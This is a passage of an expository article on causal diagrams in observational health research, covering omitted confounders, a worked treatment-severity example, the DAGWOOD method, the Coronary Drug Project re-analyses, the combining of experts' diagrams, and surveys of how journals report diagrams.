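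A typical published diagram in health research has 12 nodes and 29 arrows. Twelve nodes make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so 37 pairs have no arrow, and each missing arrow is a claim of exactly zero effect. Few authors are likely to have evidence for all 37. Most of these claims are probably approximations, and ignoring a tiny effect will usually do little damage.

The figure of 37 also leaves out assumptions about omitted common causes. *Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables*, a guide for ecologists, says that a diagram by convention includes all common causes of the cause and outcome under study, measured or not. Bollen and Pearl count the claim that two variables have no omitted common cause as another strong assumption. A standard DAG makes this claim for every pair, which adds 66 claims to the 37. The left-hand hospital diagram has no missing arrows,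 but it still makes three such claims. The false one is that no omitted variable affects both treatment and death.

When researchers are unsure whether an arrow exists, *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables* recommends drawing it as the conservative choice. But each added arrow leaves less to test, and adding arrows doesn't account for variables that nobody listed.

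### The severity example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 patients are all the same age, so age plays no part. Half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment has no effect, so 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients die with or without it.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
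| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

An analyst who relies on the diagram without severity will compare only the bottom row and report that the treatment raises the death rate by 18 percentage points. The true figure is zero. The error is the difference in how common severe illness is in the two groups, multiplied by the difference in death rates between severe and mild patients:

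(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.18

If doctors instead treated 55% of severe and 45% of mild patients, the false harm would be 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. A correct diagram would have the same arrows in both cases.

The error isn't visible in the diagram, because nothing in it shows that severity is missing. Data from a million patients would give the same 18 points with a smaller margin of error.

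Adding severity to the records might not settle the matter either. Pearce and Lawlor describe a textbook example in which the same figures require opposite analyses, depending on whether the third variable is the patient's gender or blood pressure measured after treatment. The table above is ambiguous in the same way. If staff scored severity only after treatment began, the table could mean that treatment raises the share of patients who become severely ill from 20% to 80%. Severity would then be a mediator and, if nothing else confounded the comparison, the 18-point harm would be real. The two readings share the same numbers and differ only in the direction of the arrow between treatment and severity.

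### Listing the alternatives with DAGWOOD

Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, propose a method for listing the alternatives that a diagram silently excludes. It works as follows:

1. Draw the diagram that the analysis implies, using only the cause, the outcome and the variables that the analyst adjusted for. This may differ from the diagram that the authors published.
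2. For each pair of nodes, try adding an arrow in each direction, and then an unlisted common cause.
3. Try reversing each existing arrow. If the result is not a valid alternative, reverse neighbouring arrows too, but as few as possible.
4. Keep an alternative only if it contains no loop and changes either the adjustment set or the number of routes by which the cause affects the outcome.
5. Give a reason for dismissing each alternative that remains.

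The left-hand hospital diagram, with treatment, death and age, has four such alternatives.

| Alternative | Can the hospital dismiss it? |
|---|---|
| Death affects treatment | Yes, because treatment comes first |
| Treatment affects age, which affects death | Yes, because treatment can't change a patient's age |
| Treatment and death both affect age | Yes, for the same reason |
| An unlisted variable affects both treatment and death | No |

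The one remaining alternative corresponds to the actual mistake, the assumption that nothing else affects both who gets the treatment and who dies. DAGWOOD flags this assumption, but someone who knows the ward has to identify what is missing. A ward doctor asked to justify the assumption would probably think of severity, and the analyst could then add severity to the list as a known omission.

The same alternative would remain after the hospital added severity and got the right result, because some other unlisted variable might still affect both treatment and death. The analyst therefore can't use it to tell the faulty diagram from the sound one. Haber and colleagues accept that their method cannot identify the correct diagram, but it requires the analyst to treat the diagram as invalid until there is a reason to dismiss each alternative. For the diagram with severity, the list of alternatives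 would also include severity as a mediator, so the hospital would have to check when staff recorded it.

DAGWOOD considers additions one at a time, so it can miss those that cause bias only in combination. Suppose insurance affects both severity and treatment, and smoking affects both severity and death. Severity is then a collider between insurance and smoking, and adjusting for it opens a path from treatment to death. With either addition alone, adjusting for severity would still be enough, so step 4 would discard each one and neither would appear on the list.

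Long lists are another problem. With 12 nodes, step 2 alone produces up to 198 candidates, though step 4 removes many of them. Haber and colleagues reply that the method only displays complexity already in the diagram. That is true, but a reviewer still has to check the list.

### Drawing the variables nobody measured

Ellison and Rhoma propose that a diagram of a real-world process should include all the variables involved, even those nobody has measured or thought of yet. Their general-purpose diagram shows each group of unmeasured variables as a single node, with nodes before the cause, after the outcome and in between. They argue that no study is likely to have measured every confounder, so a diagram without unmeasured confounders misrepresents what its authors know. Drawing them should encourage authors to admit the bias that may remain. Ellison and Rhoma concede that a full diagram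 is usually unnecessary for a question about one cause and one outcome, where the analyst can concentrate on likely confounders.

In the hospital example, this would mean adding a node marked "unknown causes" with arrows to treatment and death. The new back-door path has no measured variable on it, so the adjustment rule no longer gives a usable adjustment set. This is an improvement, because the hospital could no longer present the 18 points as the effect of the treatment without further argument. But the same node belongs in the diagram that includes severity and in diagrams for nearly every study without random assignment, so a reviewer learns little about this hospital from seeing it.

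A node for unmeasured causes does not always indicate a problem. *Canonical Causal Diagrams to Guide the Treatment of Missing Data* uses a single node, U, for all unmeasured common causes of the exposure and outcome, yet its diagram encodes the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Both can hold only if adjusting for the measured variables blocks every back-door path through U, and a reader would have to trace the arrows to check that.

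The node is more informative with numbers attached. By the formula above, an unknown condition that patients either have or lack could explain the whole 18 points only if the product of the two differences were 0.18. Even if every treated patient had the condition and no untreated patient did, it would have to raise the death rate by 18 points. A doctor can judge whether anything on the ward has that large an effect, and severity would be an obvious candidate.

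### Clarity or false authority

Epidemiologists disagree about whether diagrams make assumptions easier to examine or give them undeserved authority. In 2016, Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith argued in *The Tale Wagged by the DAG* that a diagram cannot help identify which omitted variables might be important. They wrote that a complete list of causes would require infinite knowledge and that nothing can replace hard thinking about biology and society.

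Pearl (2018) replies in *Comments on “The Tale Wagged by the DAG”* that no scientific model supplies information its maker left out, and that it would be a disaster if one did. He thinks diagrams show assumptions so openly that researchers can find and repair mistakes quickly. Daniel and colleagues agree with the critics that a diagram doesn't reveal omitted variables. They describe a diagram as the result of hard thinking, not a substitute for it.

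One disputed example concerns pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B3. Krieger and Davey Smith thought that two rival theories, which blamed germs and contaminated food, contained the same elements with the arrows reversed. Daniel and colleagues drew one diagram that included all the hypotheses without reversing any arrows. In the germ theory, poverty could lead to both infection and life in an institution. In the others, institutions caused pellagra through bad food, stress or vitamin deficiency. Drawing the theories exposed a disagreement that was hard to see in prose, but only evidence could show which theory was right.

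Diagrams can also expose mistakes in how analysts handle variables they already have. Van Cauwenberg and colleagues discuss a study of 17 million people that put many risk factors for death from COVID-19 into one statistical model. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than other people, and some readers took this as a causal effect. A diagram with four nodes shows two problems with that interpretation. Chronic respiratory disease is a mediator, so adjusting for it removes some of smoking's harm from the estimate. It is also a collider between smoking and unmeasured causes such as air pollution, so adjusting for it also creates a false association. The position of the node for unmeasured causes revealed this problem even though the node was vague.

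A diagram may give an analysis false authority. Ellison and Rhoma warn that diagrams could become a form of "virtue signaling" if reviewers treat the inclusion of one as evidence of careful work. Pearce and Lawlor observe that some researchers use diagram software to adjust for many variables without clear reasons, then assume the results are causal. They also note that epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer by combining many kinds of evidence, which a single diagram could not have represented.

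Much of this dispute depends on whether readers notice what a diagram omits, which experiments would have to test. If the ward doctor notices that severity is missing, he or she can fix the diagram by adding one node and two arrows, as Pearl would expect. If nobody notices, the diagram makes an 18-point error look carefully reasoned. The critics have a stronger case when a language model drafts the diagram, because Daniel and colleagues' defence depends on somebody having done the hard thinking, and a tidy graph from a single prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone has.

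## How much do diagrams drawn by experts differ?

Experts who think hard about the same problem can still draw different diagrams, and each may include a confounder that the others missed. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a scoping review, found limited information on how to consult experts when building a diagram. The comparisons between experts in this section are small, and the best evidence on whether such differences matter comes from a 1960s drug trial.

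### Two diagrams of the same problem

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, compared what people in a health service knew with what researchers had published. Their subject was online consultation in English primary care, where patients and clinicians exchange written messages. Twenty patients, health professionals, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives joined an online workshop lasting two and a half hours. They split into three groups, and each group worked on a different outcome, so no two groups drew the same problem. But the research team also drew diagrams from the literature. For one group's outcome, the use of hospital services, the two sources gave these confounders:

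| Source | Number | Confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | Patient's age, education, occupation, income, health condition and health literacy; the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Literature only | 6 | Patient's gender and reason for contact; provider's relationship with the patient and clinical experience; waiting time for other consultations; patients per provider |
| Workshop only | 2 | Patient's level of English and digital literacy |

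The two confounders from the workshop are plausible, because someone who struggles to write English or use a website is less likely to consult online and may also be more likely to end up in hospital. The team put all 15 confounders in its final diagram.

This was an imperfect test of how far independent experts disagree. The group had two half-hour sessions and ran out of time, so some of the six missing confounders might have come up in a longer discussion. The research team filled in arrows that the group had not discussed, drew the literature diagram and then combined the two. It emailed the diagrams to the participants for comment, but few replied. The literature diagram may also contain errors. The scoping review warns that earlier authors may have adjusted for a variable without any causal reasoning, and a diagram built from their papers would repeat the mistake.

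In *From open science to credible science*, Dee, Kimmel and colleagues had two co-authors each draw a causal diagram of the same ecological problem. Researchers had used shelters to cut growing-season rainfall in a New Mexico grassland by 66% for more than seven years, and the question was how much of the drought's effect on plant growth came from drier soil. The only variable that both diagrams required adjusting for was initial plant cover. One also required adjusting for other soil and vegetation conditions before the experiment, including organic matter and the mix of plant species, and the other for yearly rainfall and temperature.

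The estimates were nevertheless close. The analyses put the drought's effect on plant growth at −87.6 and −88.4, and the part that came through soil moisture at −1.7 and +0.8. We can learn little about the diagrams from the first pair, because the experimenters had assigned the shelters at random, which left no confounding to remove. The diagrams mattered more for soil moisture, which was not randomised, but both estimates were imprecise (95% intervals of −11.3 to 8.4 and −4.2 to 5.8). Both could also be wrong in the same way, because neither analysis adjusted for soil microbes. Dee and colleagues suggest that these microbes might help the ground hold water while slowing plant growth, which would hide a real effect of soil moisture.

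### Mistakes by beginners

Beginners' diagrams vary for a different reason: many beginners misapply the definitions. In an exercise at Leeds Medical School, 85 third-year students each chose a clinical question and listed likely causes of the outcome. They then used the order of events to sort these causes into confounders, mediators and variables unrelated to the supposed cause. Of the 71 who finished sorting, 60 (84.5%) misclassified at least one variable. Only 11 of the 252 variables the students called confounders were something else, compared with 70 of the 123 they called mediators.

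Sixty-six students went on to draw a diagram, and 50 of these diagrams would have led to a biased estimate of the total effect. Nine had no arrow between the supposed cause and the outcome, although that was the effect under study.

A single assessor decided which answers were right, and the students chose their own questions. The figures therefore measure errors against one person's judgment and can't show how much trained epidemiologists would disagree about the same problem. They do suggest that a hospital shouldn't use a diagram drawn by untrained staff as the standard for judging an AI's.

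### The Coronary Drug Project

To tell which of two diagrams is right, researchers need a problem whose answer they already know. The Coronary Drug Project comes close to providing one.

The project was a randomised trial of five drug treatments and a placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs, clofibrate, appeared to have no effect, as 18.2% of the men assigned to it died within five years, compared with 19.4% of those assigned to the placebo. But 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less, so the drug seemed to work for patients who took it.

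The investigators then made the same comparison in the placebo group, where 15.1% of the men who took their placebo died, compared with 28.2% of those who did not take it (James Lind Library, *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*). The gap was even wider in the placebo group of a later aspirin trial, where 5.1% of the patients who took their placebo died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not take it.

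A placebo should have almost no effect on deaths, so nearly all of the 13.1-point gap must come from other differences between the men. Those who took their pills may have looked after themselves better, and those who fell seriously ill may have stopped taking them. In a diagram, illness would be a confounder. In 1980 the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and a gap of 9.4 points remained. Many researchers concluded from this that no adjustment could make the men who took their pills comparable with those who didn't. The James Lind Library's 2009 commentary still said there was no established method for doing so.

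Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, tried again with newer methods. They used a copy of the data kept by the trial's principal statistician because the archived tapes had become corrupted. They first repeated the 1980 analysis and got slightly larger gaps than the published ones. They then changed the analysis in stages, which shows roughly which changes reduced the gap.

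| Analysis | Gap in deaths (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 14.3 | |
| Adjust for 39 variables as recorded at the start | 10.9 | −3.4 |
| Use a regression designed for yes-or-no outcomes | 10.6 | −0.3 |
| Handle missed visits differently | 7.0 | −3.6 |
| Adjust for values recorded during the trial as well | 2.5 | −4.5 |

Murray and Hernán's change to the handling of missed visits had nothing to do with choosing confounders. The 1980 analysis assumed that a man who missed a visit had taken none of his pills since his previous visit. Men were more likely to miss visits when they were close to death, so this rule moved dying men into the group counted as not taking the placebo. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last recorded level of pill-taking and ended his follow-up at his third missed visit in a row.

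The last step dealt with men whose health changed. A man might be fairly well at the start, develop heart failure in the third year, stop taking his pills and die in the fourth. Adjusting for his health at the start would miss this change. Ordinary adjustment for his later health is also risky, because with a real drug the heart failure could both mediate the effect of earlier doses and confound the effect of later ones.

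Murray and Hernán used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people who did something unusual for their condition. Suppose two of ten ill men and eight of ten healthy men take their pills. In the simplest version, each ill pill-taker counts as five men and each healthy one as 1.25. After weighting, the pill-takers and the non-takers each represent ten ill and ten healthy men, so illness no longer differs between the groups. The real analysis repeated this kind of calculation at each visit, using each man's history up to then.

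The re-analysis used the investigators' own list of variables, minus one with too much missing data, so none of the improvement came from thinking of a new characteristic. The last two steps still removed 8.1 of the 11.8 points. The final step did add nodes to the DAG, because heart failure at the start and heart failure in the third year are separate variables. The 1980 team had collected many of these later values but had no established method for using them, so a perfect diagram would have shown them what to adjust for, but they would still have lacked a way to do it.

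How much of the gap each adjustment step removes also depends on the analysis. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, took account of when each man died and compared taking at least 80% of the placebo throughout with never doing so. This time, adjusting for the starting values removed most of the gap, which fell from 9.6 points to 1.5, and adding the later values reduced it to 0.01. Other versions of the analysis gave final estimates from −0.7 to 4.5.

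The estimate of 0.01 is imprecise, since its 95% interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 and includes the gap that remained in 1980. The 2016 estimate of 2.5 is more precise, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Together, the two estimates make it likely that good data and suitable methods can remove most of the bias.

### When the choice of diagram mattered

The right answer for this trial is nearly known, so researchers have also tried language models and search algorithms on it. In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) used the trial to compare several ways of creating the diagram, which differed in how they chose variables and arrows. They took a minimal adjustment set from each diagram and used it to estimate the placebo's effect.

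When the analyses used only the values recorded at the start, all the diagrams' adjustment sets gave similar, biased estimates. This is probably because every analysis lacked data on the men's later health, which no choice of starting values could replace. An overseer could have mistaken the agreement between diagrams for confirmation that the estimate was correct.

The choice of diagram mattered more once Debertin and colleagues added the later values through weighting. The best results came from the diagram that began with prognostic factors, which are variables that affect or predict the outcome. They recommend that people who draw a diagram by hand start by listing all of these factors. Including a prognostic factor that doesn't influence the treatment can make the estimate more precise without adding bias, but including a variable that affects only the treatment may leave more bias.

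This is one trial with an unusual treatment, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the advice would have helped the hospital. A doctor asked to list what makes patients on the ward more likely to die would probably name how ill they are almost immediately, before anyone asked how doctors prescribe.

### Agreeing about a text

People can agree much more closely when the question is what a document claims. Eleven trained annotators drew causal graphs of real medical, business and legal texts for *iTAG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used the graphs to test software that extracts them from text. The annotators worked from a fixed list of three to ten concepts per text and marked only the direct causal links that the text supported. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so they had about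 a fifth of the disagreement that chance would produce.

That figure doesn't apply to diagrams of the world. The annotators didn't have to think of the variables, which is where the workshop and the literature differed, and the text could settle many disputes. They could also agree on what a text said when the text was wrong. If the hospital's report on its treatment never mentioned severity, for example, eleven careful readers might all draw the AI's faulty diagram, which would give an alpha of 1.

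### Why a majority vote can fail

When experts' diagrams disagree, keeping each arrow that most of them include may not produce a valid diagram. *Aggregating Causal Judgements* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2006) shows this with an example in which an aid agency asks three experts about famine. All three think that rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the rest.

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
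|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields → famine | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Famine → political conflict | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Political conflict → crop yields | no | yes | yes | 2 |

None of the experts' diagrams has a loop, but the majority's diagram runs from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields, so it is not a DAG and gives no adjustment set. Keeping every arrow that anyone drew creates the same loop. A program can break the loop by deleting an arrow, and Wang and colleagues use a fixed procedure to repair loops in their annotators' majority graphs. But a repaired graph may be one that no expert would defend.

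Keeping only the arrows that all the experts drew avoids loops, but a missing arrow means there is no effect. In the famine example, only the arrow from rainfall to crop yields remains, so the combined diagram rules out three effects that two of the three experts believe in.

Voting can also mislead when there is no loop. Suppose three doctors consider whether diabetes confounds the effect of the hospital's treatment on death. The first thinks diabetes affects both treatment and death, the second only treatment, and the third only death. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the merged diagram shows diabetes as a confounder, although only one doctor thinks it is.

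Averaging the experts' probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Bradley and colleagues consider two experts who agree that drought and political instability are independent but disagree about how likely each is. Suppose the first gives each event a probability of 0.8 and the second gives each 0.2. Since both experts treat the events as independent, the first must give a probability of 0.64 that both happen, and the second 0.04. The averages are 0.5 for drought, 0.5 for instability and 0.34 for both together. Independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both together, so the averages imply an association that both experts reject. With equal weights, this happens whenever the experts disagree about the probabilities of both events. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend settling the causal diagram first and then combining the probabilities in a way that is consistent with it, so the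 agency would still have to resolve the loop.

A majority vote is the wrong test for finding omissions. If only one nurse in ten has noticed that a certain doctor reserves the treatment for the sickest patients, the other nine would outvote her. Rodrigues and colleagues kept confounders that only one of their two sources had proposed. Requiring both sources to agree would have cut their 15 confounders to seven. Each added confounder still needs checking, because it may turn out to be a mediator or a collider.

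### What an expert diagram can be used for

Researchers often score a language model's diagram against a reference graph drawn by experts. The online consultation example shows how such a score can mislead. If the literature diagram were the reference, the workshop group would have found seven of its 13 confounders (54%), and the two other confounders the group proposed would count as errors, even though the research team accepted both into the final diagram. A language model that proposed the same two would also have lost marks.

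An expert diagram is still better evidence than an arbitrary one, particularly if its authors give reasons for their arrows and omissions. But people can dispute it, so when another diagram scores low against it, someone should check the individual differences before calling them mistakes.

The differences can also show a reviewer where to look. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* describes a method in which researchers publish every diagram they found that fits the patterns in their data, so that other teams can focus on the uncertain parts. Dee and colleagues likewise present both ecologists' diagrams and estimate the effect under each. At the hospital, a reviewer could estimate the effect under each of two doctors' diagrams. If only one diagram included severity, the estimates would be far apart, and the reviewer would know to resolve that disagreement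 first.

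## Do authors, reviewers and readers use published diagrams as a check?

Reviewers can compare diagrams only if authors publish them, and most observational health studies don't include any. *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies*, by Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, examined 623 studies from 2003, 2013 and 2023 in ten high-impact medical and epidemiological journals. Only 42 (6.7%) reported choosing confounders with a causal model, 35 using a diagram and seven using words. Another 281 (45.1%) gave no reason for their choice. Most of the others chose variables with a known association with the outcome (22.3%) or used a statistical rule (19.4%). Either method could lead the hospital to adjust for blood pressure, which predicts death but is a mediator.

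None of the 228 studies from 2003 reported a causal model, compared with 37 of the 164 from 2023 (22.6%). The share that gave no reason fell only from 48.7% to 41.5%. Practice differs between fields. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* found diagrams in 31% of 130 studies of causal questions, most of them from two epidemiology journals. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) found a causal graph in only three of 58 papers on risk factors from the Lancet, BMJ and JAMA families of journals.

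### What authors report about their diagrams

Authors who use a diagram don't always show it. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned causal diagrams prominently or cited DAGitty, a free program for drawing and analysing them. Of these, 144 (62%) made a diagram available. In most of the rest, the authors wrote little more than that they had used one to choose variables. A few authors meant to share a diagram, but the supplementary file was missing or the web link was invalid. Some of those links may have broken after publication. One article printed the wrong figure, a mistake that anyone who had tried to use the figure would probably have noticed.

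Only 48 articles (21%) stated the estimand, the exact quantity the authors meant to estimate. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an adjustment set is right. Adjusting for blood pressure is a mistake if the hospital wants to know the total effect of its treatment, but it may be correct if the hospital wants to know only the part that bypasses blood pressure. About half of the articles (49%) reported the adjustment set their diagram implied.

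Of the 144 available diagrams, 53 (37%) showed at least one unobserved variable, and eight (6%) came with a citation for at least one arrow. No article reported testing its diagram against the data. These figures may not be typical, because Tennant and colleagues searched abstracts, and many researchers who use diagrams probably don't mention them there.

In a more recent survey, *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 diagrams from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, which are among the most selective journals in medicine. They included only studies that made a diagram available and used it to choose variables.

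| What the authors reported | Diagrams (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Published evidence for the arrows, with citations | 11 (15%) |
| Evidence for the arrows, without citations | 11 (15%) |
| Nothing about evidence for the arrows | 50 (70%) |
| Involvement of experts | 11 (15%) |
| That they drew the diagram at the design stage | 26 (36%) |

Some teams may have consulted experts or drawn their diagram early without reporting it, but readers can't give them credit for this. Timing matters because researchers who already have their data may draw a diagram around the available variables, which is one reason Feeney and colleagues recommend registering the diagram in advance.

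Authors often know about an important variable and still leave it out of the diagram. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* (Watson, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 studies of surgery and the care around it. Six didn't mention unmeasured variables, seven acknowledged them in the text but omitted them from the diagram, and two drew them without discussing them. Only three both drew and discussed them. One of the three, a study of social inequality and survival from head and neck cancer, had no record of patients' HPV infections, which can cause such cancers. It used the tumour's location as a substitute and cited evidence for doing so. In the remaining study, the researchers drew the diagram before collecting data on every variable in it.

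### When the analysis departs from the diagram

In 39 of Deng and Du's 72 cases (54%), the authors' analysis didn't match their own diagram. Of the 67 diagrams used explicitly to identify confounders, 19 (28%) included at least one confounder that the authors didn't fully adjust for. Missing data was the reason in 15 of these cases, and the authors justified the omission in the other four.

Suppose the hospital's analysts place severity correctly in the diagram, but staff recorded it for only a third of patients, so the analysts leave it out of the calculation. Their result would be as wrong as if they had left severity out of the diagram too. A ward doctor who checked only the diagram would approve it. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to compare the diagram with the list of variables in the analysis.

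In 23 of the 72 cases (32%), other authors adjusted for variables that their diagram gave no reason to include. The extra variables were not confounders in 16 of these cases and were missing from the diagram in the other seven. Adjusting for an extra cause of the outcome may do no harm, but adjusting for a mediator or collider can bias the estimate. A reader can't tell which of these a variable is if it isn't in the diagram.

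Deng and Du didn't measure how the mismatches changed the results, so 54% is not an error rate. But in all these cases, a reader who relied on the diagram would have been wrong about what the authors had adjusted for.

Tennant and colleagues also found that in 159 of the 234 articles they reviewed (68%), the main results came from an adjustment set that differed from the diagram's or had an unclear origin. One team added variables "because of their well-established association with exposure and outcome". If those variables cause both, they are confounders and should have been in the diagram.

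### How to draw a diagram that others can check

*How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, the scoping review, compares 11 sources of guidance and recommends a six-step procedure. Combined with the advice of Tennant and colleagues and of Feeney and colleagues, it comes to this:

1. **State the question.** Define the population, the treatment, the outcome and the effect of interest, preferably before designing the study.
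2. **List the common causes.** Start with those of the treatment and the outcome, then look for common causes of any two variables already on the list. Consult both the literature and people who know the subject.
3. **Include unmeasured variables.** A confounder belongs in the diagram even if nobody can measure it.
4. **Consider how the data arose.** Add nodes for who entered the study and for measurement errors, where these matter. In a study of exercise and memory, for example, people with poor memories may misreport how much they exercised.
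5. **Justify each arrow and each missing arrow.** Record the reasons, and arrange the nodes so that time runs in one direction across the page.
6. **Report the adjustment set.** Include the variables that nobody measured. Publish the estimate from this set, or the closest available one, separately from any others.
7. **Compare alternatives.** If experts disagree, publish the rival diagrams and estimate the effect under each.

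Some evidence supports the advice about layout. When Tennant and colleagues extracted data from the 144 diagrams, they made counting errors in about 30% of those that ran consistently from left to right or top to bottom, compared with 41% of those with no consistent direction. The difference is uncertain because few diagrams had a consistent layout.

Researchers disagree about step 5. Tennant and colleagues think authors should concentrate on justifying missing arrows, because a missing arrow is the stronger claim, and they call citations for arrows "arguably unnecessary". Deng and Du treat the lack of these citations as a weakness. Tennant and colleagues are right that including a doubtful arrow is usually safer than leaving it out. But an arrow's direction can also change the adjustment set, as it does for severity, so authors should at least give evidence for the direction. Deng and Du's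 survey would have been more informative about the strongest assumptions if it had reported how many authors justified their missing arrows.

The order of work also affects what happens to pairs of variables that researchers overlook. Six of the 11 sources in the scoping review recommend starting with few arrows and adding more where an effect seems possible, which leaves an overlooked pair unconnected. Two recommend connecting every pair and then deleting arrows for stated reasons, which leaves an overlooked pair connected. The second approach is safer, but with 12 variables it means considering 66 pairs. A prompt that tells a language model to draw a whole graph with few arrows uses the riskier approach.

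### Building a diagram from published studies

Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, offer a more systematic way to find the variables. Their method starts with a literature search, preferably a systematic review, and then has three stages:

1. **Mapping.** For each study, draw an arrow from the exposure to the outcome. Add every variable that the study adjusted for as a common cause of both, and connect these variables to one another. The result shows what the study's analysis implied, whether or not it was right.
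2. **Translation.** Examine each arrow in both directions. Does the cause come before the effect? Is the link plausible, and does any theory support it? Then imagine everyone in the sample exposed, and then everyone unexposed, and ask whether the outcome would differ. Reverse or delete arrows that fail, but don't delete one only because it lacks a theory.
3. **Integration.** Combine the remaining arrows into one diagram and examine any new pairs that this creates. Add important variables that the studies missed, and merge nodes that mean nearly the same thing.

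A decision log records the reasons for each judgement, so a reader can challenge a particular one. Ferguson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical study of whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. The study adjusts for the adolescent's sex and use of other substances, so the mapping step treats both as confounders. The translation step shows that neither is a confounder, because the adolescent's substance use comes after the parents' past drinking and may be a mediator, while sex may influence the adolescent's drinking but not the parents' past drinking. The method can therefore correct mistakes in published studies as well as collect variables from them.

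The method is less reliable at finding what the literature omits. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the true causal structure and that much of the confounding in the diagram is based more on theory than on evidence. If every study of the hospital's treatment had adjusted only for age, mapping would not add severity to the diagram, and someone would have to think of it during integration.

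The literature can also be too small or too large. *Building causal models in pain research* found only five relevant studies, which had adjusted for between one and eight confounders and reported no diagrams. All five were about how chronic pain begins, but the paper was about why it persists. According to the scoping review, the method quickly becomes impractical when the literature is large.

Careless mapping can introduce further errors. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* used statistically significant links from published studies as arrows, then assigned directions and merged overlapping concepts. This method can add false arrows, because a significant association may come from confounding, and miss real ones, because a real effect may not reach significance in a small study.

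There is little sign that researchers follow the full procedure. Watson and colleagues scored the 19 studies in their sample against it and found no evidence of mapping in any. Only one study reported the thought experiment, and none cited the protocol, although 15 appeared after it went online. Watson and colleagues note that some authors may have done more than they reported.

### Do peer reviewers catch wrong arrows?

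These surveys measure what authors reported and whether their analyses were consistent with their diagrams, not how many arrows were wrong. Tennant and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether the diagrams were plausible. *Prediction or causality*, another review of observational studies, explains that judging whether a study included the right confounders requires expertise in the study's subject. No small team could have that expertise for every topic in a survey of 72 diagrams.

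The surveys also provide little evidence about peer review. Reviewers either missed the mismatches that Deng and Du found or accepted them, perhaps for good reasons. But a survey of published papers can't count the mistakes that reviewers caught, because authors would have corrected them or journals would have rejected the papers. No study appears to have directly examined whether reviewers notice wrong arrows or missing confounders in diagrams.

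The closest research concerns parts of a paper other than diagrams. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* obtained submitted abstracts and reviewers' comments from *The BMJ* for papers with inconsistent causal language, then compared the submitted and published versions to see whether the wording had changed in response to reviewers or editors. Researchers could study diagrams the same way, using the versions that journals keep.

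Giving reviewers a checklist may not be enough to improve the papers they review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined two studies of 152 manuscripts, both by one team at a single Spanish journal. When reviewers used a reporting checklist, the final manuscripts improved by 0.19 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the true effect could be zero. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), a trial by the same team, also tested adding a statistical reviewer and, as its title indicates, found a benefit. A well-reported diagram can still be wrong, though better reporting would make a wrong arrow easier to find.

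Journals give reviewers little reason to look at the arrows in a causal diagram. According to Reinhammar and Waernbaum, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *JAMA* all refer authors to STROBE, a 22-item checklist for reporting observational studies. Watson and colleagues note that STROBE covers how authors addressed bias but doesn't mention causal diagrams. *JAMA* also asks for a rationale for the variables in a regression, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* asks how authors dealt with unmeasured confounding. An author could satisfy either request without a diagram.

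### Lessons for drafted diagrams

Publishing a diagram lets others check it but doesn't ensure that they will. Dijk, Caulley and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *From complexity to clarity* that a wrong diagram may give its author unfounded confidence, but argue that it also helps readers explain why they disagree with a study.

Software could prevent some of the failures reported in the surveys. A program could work out the adjustment set from the AI's diagram, compare it with the variables in the analysis and flag any difference. That would catch both kinds of mismatch that Deng and Du found. The program could also reject a diagram submitted without a stated question or without a recorded reason for each missing arrow.

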